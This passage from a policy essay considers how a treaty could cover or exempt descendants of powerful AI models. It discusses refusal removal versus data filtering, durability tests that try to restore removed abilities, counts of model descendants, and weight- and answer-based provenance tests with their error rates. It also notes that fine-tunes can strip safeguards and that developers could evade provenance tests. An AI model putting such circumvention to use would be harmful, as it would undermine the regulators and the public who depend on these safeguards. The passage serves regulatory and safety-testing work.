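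A difference between refusals and knowledge would explain these results. A model trained to refuse still has the underlying abilities, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals. If the model never acquired the knowledge, the attacker has to teach it to the model. O'Brien's team suspects that this is why filtering works for scientific facts but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which require no precise knowledge.

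C, as defined earlier, is a model's dangerous ability without safeguards. Filtering lowers C, but refusals leave it high. If C is below the treaty's threshold because the ancestor lacks the knowledge, then its exact copies, quantized versions and fine-tunes without refusals will normally lack it too, so one finding about the ancestor could exempt most of its family. Refusals can't justify such an exemption, however well they work when the ancestor is tested, because each descendant may have lost them.

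*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the developer of a closed model could give the public a filtered version and reserve the full one for trusted users. A treaty could then cover the full version and its descendants but exempt the filtered version and its descendants, even though the same company made both with similar amounts of computing.

A family exemption should end for any descendant that someone has trained further than the testers did or merged with a model outside the family. It should also end for any copy that has regained the missing knowledge, and for everything made from that copy.

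### What a durability test could require

A treaty body would first remove the model's refusals and measure what it can do. It would then fine-tune the model on unrelated text and measure again. As Qi and colleagues argue, a model that has really lost some knowledge should not regain it from data that does not contain it. If the score recovers, the ability was only hidden, and the application should fail.

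Next, independent teams would try to restore the ability as cheaply as they could. They should try fine-tuning, methods that need no training, quantization and merging, and repeat each attack with different random choices. They should also test the model with relevant documents supplied. The test questions need careful design, because O'Brien's team found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on a widely used biology test, well above random guessing.

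The result should be the least cost at which any team succeeded, not the average. If an attack costs $50 a run and works one time in five, its expected cost is $50 / 0.2 = $250. Computing is best stated in FLOP, since rental prices change, with the amount and kind of specialist data listed separately. Qi's team mentions a useful model from another industry, in which a "TL-15" rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A certificate for an AI model, with invented figures, might read:

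> With its refusals removed, this model lacks the listed abilities. The least resource-intensive method found for restoring them used 3 × 10^21 FLOP and 200 million tokens of specialist text. Testers tried fine-tuning, merging, quantization and methods that require no training. They did not test the model with outside search tools. This statement is valid for one year.

The figure is an upper limit on the true minimum cost, because someone may soon find a cheaper method. Certificates should therefore expire, and the body should be able to withdraw them early.

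The treaty would also have to set a passing level. Under the illustrative clause for inheritance by default, the test is whether further training of up to 10^22 FLOP restores a lost ability. The filtered ancestor with a trillion weights would fail if restoring the ability takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, the lower estimate, and pass if it takes 5.5 × 10^22, the higher one. A fixed limit makes the test harder for small models to pass, since 10^22 FLOP is over 40 percent of the compute used to train O'Brien's models. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that nobody would use a significant fraction of a model's original training compute on an attack, because they could train their own model instead. For the same reason, drafters could cap the limit at a small percentage of the original training compute.

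No one has shown that a published defence meets such a standard on a model large enough for a treaty to cover. A treaty could still offer the exemption now, which would give developers a reason to filter their data and to pay for tests on large models. But regulators might grant it too easily. In 2024, a regulator that relied on TAR's reported averages might well have certified a model whose protection failed when other researchers ran the same attacks a few more times.

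## How many descendants there are and whether descent can be proved

Exempting a whole family of models saves work only if the family is large and regulators can tell which models belong to it. Opponents of inheritance by default say descendants are too numerous to regulate and too hard to trace. The best evidence on both points comes from Hugging Face, although its data cover only models published there.

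### Models and their descendants

In their 2025 snapshot of 1.86 million models, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 recorded links between a model and a fine-tune of it, 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child, and 10,965 chains of four generations. A few families ran to nearly 40 generations. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report, Hugging Face held 2.96 million public models by August 2026, up from 2.43 million earlier in the year. That is around 2,500 new models a day.

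Alibaba's Qwen models have the most descendants, but counts vary by source. In its spring report on open models, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. The August report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Growth at that rate explains most of the rise since March, but not Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000, reported by Fortune (2026).

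The undated dataset *hf derivatives monthly* divides descendants by type.

| Original developer | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 1,761 | 134,553 |
| Google | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 218 | 74,703 |
| Meta | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 | 940 | 38,818 |
| DeepSeek | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 | 460 | 7,439 |

The dataset's twenty largest families have 423,899 descendants between them, and Qwen and Google account for almost half. The merges column is zero in every row, so the dataset apparently does not record them. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of descendant. The dataset probably undercounts quantized versions. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format used mainly to run quantized models on ordinary computers. Qwen published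 only 54 of these.

Seventy percent of Qwen's recorded descendants are adapters, and leaving them out would cut the count from 134,553 to 40,233. Drafters must therefore decide whether an adapter file that has not been combined with the ancestor counts as a descendant. The illustrative clause for inheritance by default is unclear on this point and should be made clear, because someone can distribute an adapter that removes refusals.

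### Descendants of models large enough to cover

None of these counts is broken down by the ancestor's training compute, so the number of descendants a treaty would cover is uncertain, though certainly far below the totals. The third-largest family in the dataset, with 38,823 descendants, comes from Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. DeepSeek's descendants come from 68 originals, and MIRI estimates that training even DeepSeek-R1 took less than half of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

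The number of descendants is likely to grow. The AI Wire reports that the largest open model Chinese developers released each month in 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, and that most American releases above 100 billion weights were built on Chinese models. A treaty would therefore often have to follow descent across borders.

The calculations below assume 10,000 covered descendants. This figure is invented, but it is somewhat larger than DeepSeek's whole recorded family.

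Regulators could shorten the list by ignoring models with few downloads, but popularity is a poor guide to danger. According to the AI Wire, 1.5 percent of models account for 99.2 percent of downloads, and 85.6 percent have fewer than 200 downloads. (In March, Hugging Face put the share below 200 at about half, so the two reports probably counted differently.) No model published in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of those date from 2022. Models with under a billion weights account for 83 percent of downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1 percent. A cut-off based on downloads would therefore tend to spare the most capable models, and an uploader could stay below it by posting the same weights under several names.

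### What coverage would cost

The total burden is the sum, over all duties, of each duty's cost times the number of descendants subject to it. The $5,600 in this table is the minimum computed earlier for the clause's retraining test. The other costs are invented, and the $5 is for five minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour.

| Duty | Descendants subject to it | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
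| Name the parent | 10,000 | $5 | $50,000 |
| Pass the retraining test | 10,000 | $5,600 | $56 million |
| Pass a full safety evaluation | 10,000 | $50,000 | $500 million |
| Full evaluation, except for quantized versions | 7,650 | $50,000 | $382.5 million |
| Retraining test only for makers who seek removal from coverage | 200 | $5,600 | $1.1 million |

The choice of duty affects the total cost much more than the number of descendants does. A full evaluation costs 10,000 times as much as the light duty of naming the parent. Even if there were ten times as many covered descendants as assumed, the light duty would cost only $500,000 in total.

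A treaty could handle exact copies automatically. A hosting site can compute a file's hash, a short code derived from its contents, and look it up in a list of hashes of covered models. Identical files have identical hashes, so the uploader wouldn't have to do anything. This method would miss modified copies, because changing even one weight changes the hash. The counts above don't separate exact copies from modified ones, so it is hard to estimate how much work this would save.

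Quantized versions need a different method. A regulator could give each one its parent's status without testing it, as long as its restored weights closely match the parent's. The table applies DeepSeek's quantized share, 23.5 percent, to all covered descendants. At Qwen's recorded share of 7 percent, skipping these tests would save only $36 million of the $500 million.

The last row has a much larger effect. It assumes that 2 percent of makers want their models removed from coverage and that nobody else has to test anything. The number of descendants is therefore a strong objection to a treaty that requires evaluating each one, but a weak objection to covering them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a growing group of organisations that quantize, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. A company that makes many descendants this way could automate the light duty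 with a script that fills in the parent's name.

### How often people name the parent

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30 percent of models on Hugging Face name a parent model. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent, so this figure is not the share of modified models that name their parent.

Descriptions written by uploaders help somewhat. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined the records of over 800,000 models and found that about 60 percent had no description or one that did not usefully identify the original model. After checking 500 descriptions by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining 330,000 named the immediate parent. Many named only the model at the root of the family. That would be enough if a treaty covered the root, since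 all its descendants would be covered too. But if a company had turned an uncovered base into a covered model by further training, a descendant of the company's version might name only the base, and its description would not show that it was covered.

*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested whether the parents of 2,055 models could be identified from the text of their descriptions after the site's structured field for the parent was removed. A simple program that picked out model names found the right parent in 54.3 percent of cases, and that parent was almost always the first model named in the text. A site could use a program like this to suggest a parent and ask the uploader to confirm it.

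Software can also guess how someone made a model. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that over half of the entries for licence and for method of reuse, such as fine-tuning or merging, were empty. They trained a program to fill the gaps using each model's tags and the names of the settings in the configuration file that software needs to load its weights. This raised the number of chains they could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788. These are predictions, so a regulator could use them to decide where to look but shouldn't treat them as proof.

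Open-source licences already impose a duty about as easy to meet as naming the parent, and most uploaders neglect it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models labelled with common permissive licences, which require people to pass on the licence text and a copyright notice. Only 3.2 percent of the models had both, compared with 74.2 percent of the applications on GitHub that used such models. The duty is equally easy to meet in both places, so difficulty cannot explain the difference. Laufer and colleagues found that the licences differed in about 15 percent of 320,065 parent-child pairs. The child's licence was often less restrictive than the parent's, even where this might breach the parent's terms.

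A hosting site could require uploaders to name the model's parent or declare that there is none. That would produce many more answers, but someone hiding a model's origin could lie, so regulators would still need a way to test descent.

### Comparing weights

If both models' weights are available, a tester can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses such a comparison to calculate a p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would be at least as similar as the two being tested.

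One version of the test uses the fact that reordering a model's internal units, along with their connections, doesn't change its behaviour. Training from scratch puts the units in an arbitrary order, so two independent models should be no more alike in their existing order than after a shuffle. A fine-tune keeps its ancestor's order. Suppose four corresponding weights are 0.8, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.3 in a covered model and 0.79, 0.12, −0.5 and 0.31 in a suspected descendant. The squared differences add up to 0.0006. If the tester swaps the suspect's first two weights with each other, and its last two, the total rises to about 2.2.

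The researchers used 99 shuffles. If the models are independent, the unshuffled order has about one chance in 100 of being the closest match, so this version cannot give a p-value below 0.01. Two other versions can produce much smaller p-values by combining results from each of a model's 32 layers. The researchers tried the tests on 21 models whose origins are publicly documented and whose weights have the same layout as Llama 7B's. A person could defeat the simple comparison by reordering a copied model's units, but the researchers report that a more robust version is also effective in practice. Still, 21 models with one layout are a small sample for a treaty to rely on.

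Showing that two models are related also does not prove that one descends from the other, because two fine-tunes of the same base will look related. If the base is uncovered and one fine-tune is covered, finding that the two fine-tunes are related does not settle whether the second is covered. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* looked for a measure that changes steadily in one direction during fine-tuning, which could show which of two models came first. Only one type of layer showed this pattern almost consistently. Publication dates can help, since a parent must exist before its child, but a developer can publish a model long after training it.

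### Comparing answers

If a company offers a model only as an online service, a tester can ask it questions but cannot inspect its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. It sends the same short, random prompts to the suspected descendant and its possible ancestor, avoiding prompts that most models would complete identically. For each prompt, it compares only the first token of the two answers:

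similarity = prompts with the same first token / all prompts

Even unrelated models agree quite often, so the test also measures the suspect's similarity to a set of unrelated control models. Suppose a suspect matches the possible ancestor on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 450. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 170 prompts. If the suspect had matched the ancestor on only 460, the tester would have little evidence of descent.

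Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on two collections totalling over 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90 and 95 percent of the pairs it identified as related really were (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of all the related pairs (its recall). These are good results for a test that needs only a model's answers, but the largest model tested had four billion weights, about a hundredth as many as the largest Llama model.

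The researchers warn that extensive fine-tuning or changes to a model's structure can make the test miss a true descendant, and that models trained on similar data may look related when they are not. They also did not test the method against people trying to avoid detection, for example by adding noise to the answers. *Stemma* (2026) similarly assumes that nobody has adapted the suspected model to detect the test questions or alter its answers, though a company that wanted to hide a model's origin might well do so.

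The stripped fine-tune should be among the easier of the five imagined descendants to identify, because removing refusals doesn't necessarily change how a model continues ordinary text. The letter sorter would be much harder to identify, since most of its weights are gone and it may answer every prompt with a subject label, but regulators have the least reason to worry about it.

Testers can identify descendants more reliably when they have more access to the models. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) distinguishes services that reveal the probability of each possible token from those that return only text. Probabilities contain more information, because two models can produce the same word but assign it very different probabilities. Stemma needs these probabilities from the possible ancestor but only text from the suspected descendant. A treaty could require developers of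 covered models to give the treaty body this access, so that it could run tests without waiting for their help.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises many existing methods for relying on thresholds chosen from experience, or for picking the most similar model from a list of candidates. Picking the most similar model can give a wrong answer when the true parent is missing from the list, since some model is always the most similar. It also works poorly for merged models, which have more than one parent, because it names only one.

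### False matches across a whole site

A test with a low error rate can still produce mostly wrong matches if it is used on enough unrelated models. Suppose a regulator tests two million unrelated models and the test wrongly matches 1 percent of them to a covered ancestor. That makes 20,000 false matches. If there are also 10,000 true descendants and the test finds 85 percent of them, it produces 8,500 correct matches. The share of matches that are correct is

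8,500 / (8,500 + 20,000) = 30 percent

So seven out of ten people whose models were matched would have done nothing to bring their models under the treaty. The precision that Nikolić and colleagues report does not rule this out, because precision depends on the share of tested pairs that are related, and descendants of covered models are rare on a public site.

The problem gets worse as the number of covered ancestors grows. If a regulator compares an unrelated model with 100 of them, and each comparison has an independent 1 percent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100).

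Regulators can avoid most of these errors by narrowing the search first. A model with 300 million weights is not a quantized copy of one with a trillion, and configuration files show whether two models have the same layout. If all the true descendants share the covered ancestor's layout but only 5 percent of the unrelated models do, comparing layouts rules out 95 percent of the unrelated models without excluding any descendants.

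| How the regulator uses the test | False matches | Correct matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every model, 1 percent false-match rate | 20,000 | 8,500 | 30% |
| On every model, 0.1 percent false-match rate | 2,000 | 8,500 | 81% |
| Only on models with a matching layout, 1 percent rate | 1,000 | 8,500 | 89% |
| The same, followed by a second independent test | 10 | 7,225 | 99.9% |

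The second test removes nearly all the false matches but also misses another 1,275 true descendants. These figures probably overstate its benefit, because the two tests may be wrong for the same reason, such as similar training data. Starting from a layout match also makes it easier for someone to escape detection by cutting out a few layers.

The list of possible ancestors is at least short. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) traced 52,227 published language models to 299 base models, and the fifteen most common accounted for 85.8 percent.

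### Who should have to prove what

Nikolić and colleagues point out that a false match can lead to legal action or force a company to withdraw and retrain a model, while a missed descendant leaves a known problem in use. How sure a regulator needs to be should therefore depend on what happens after a match.

In the earlier invented example, covering a descendant prevented $2,000 of harm on average. If a model has a 30 percent chance of being a descendant, the expected benefit of covering it is $600. That justifies asking the maker to name the parent, or paying someone at the hosting site to look at the model for an hour. It does not justify a compulsory $5,600 test. Even certainty about descent would not justify the test, because the benefit would be only $2,000. Evidence about the model's behaviour can change this. If the model is known to give dangerous help, covering it prevents $2 million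 of harm under the same assumptions, so even a 30 percent chance of descent makes the test worthwhile.

The regulator should have to prove descent, because it can obtain the covered model's weights, run several tests and publish their error rates, while a hobbyist whose model has been wrongly matched may not know why. One match from a scan of the whole site should count only as a reason to investigate. A declared parent, or a very close match between weights, should be enough to presume descent.

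The maker should then be able to rebut the presumption at little expense. The easiest way is to name the real parent. The regulator can run the same test on that model, and if the suspected descendant resembles it much more closely than it resembles the covered model, the match was probably false. A maker that claims to have trained a very large model from scratch should have records. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, training a model like the largest Llama would take at least $20 million of computing, and spending that much would normally leave invoices. A company that offers a model only online could let an inspector compare its weights with the covered model's in confidence. A regulator can reasonably count a refusal against the company.

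Once descent is established, the maker should bear the burden of proving that the model has lost its ancestor's dangerous abilities. The maker knows what changes were made and benefits from showing that they worked. If a descent test misses a dangerous descendant, regulators can still evaluate its abilities directly, as they would for a model trained from scratch.
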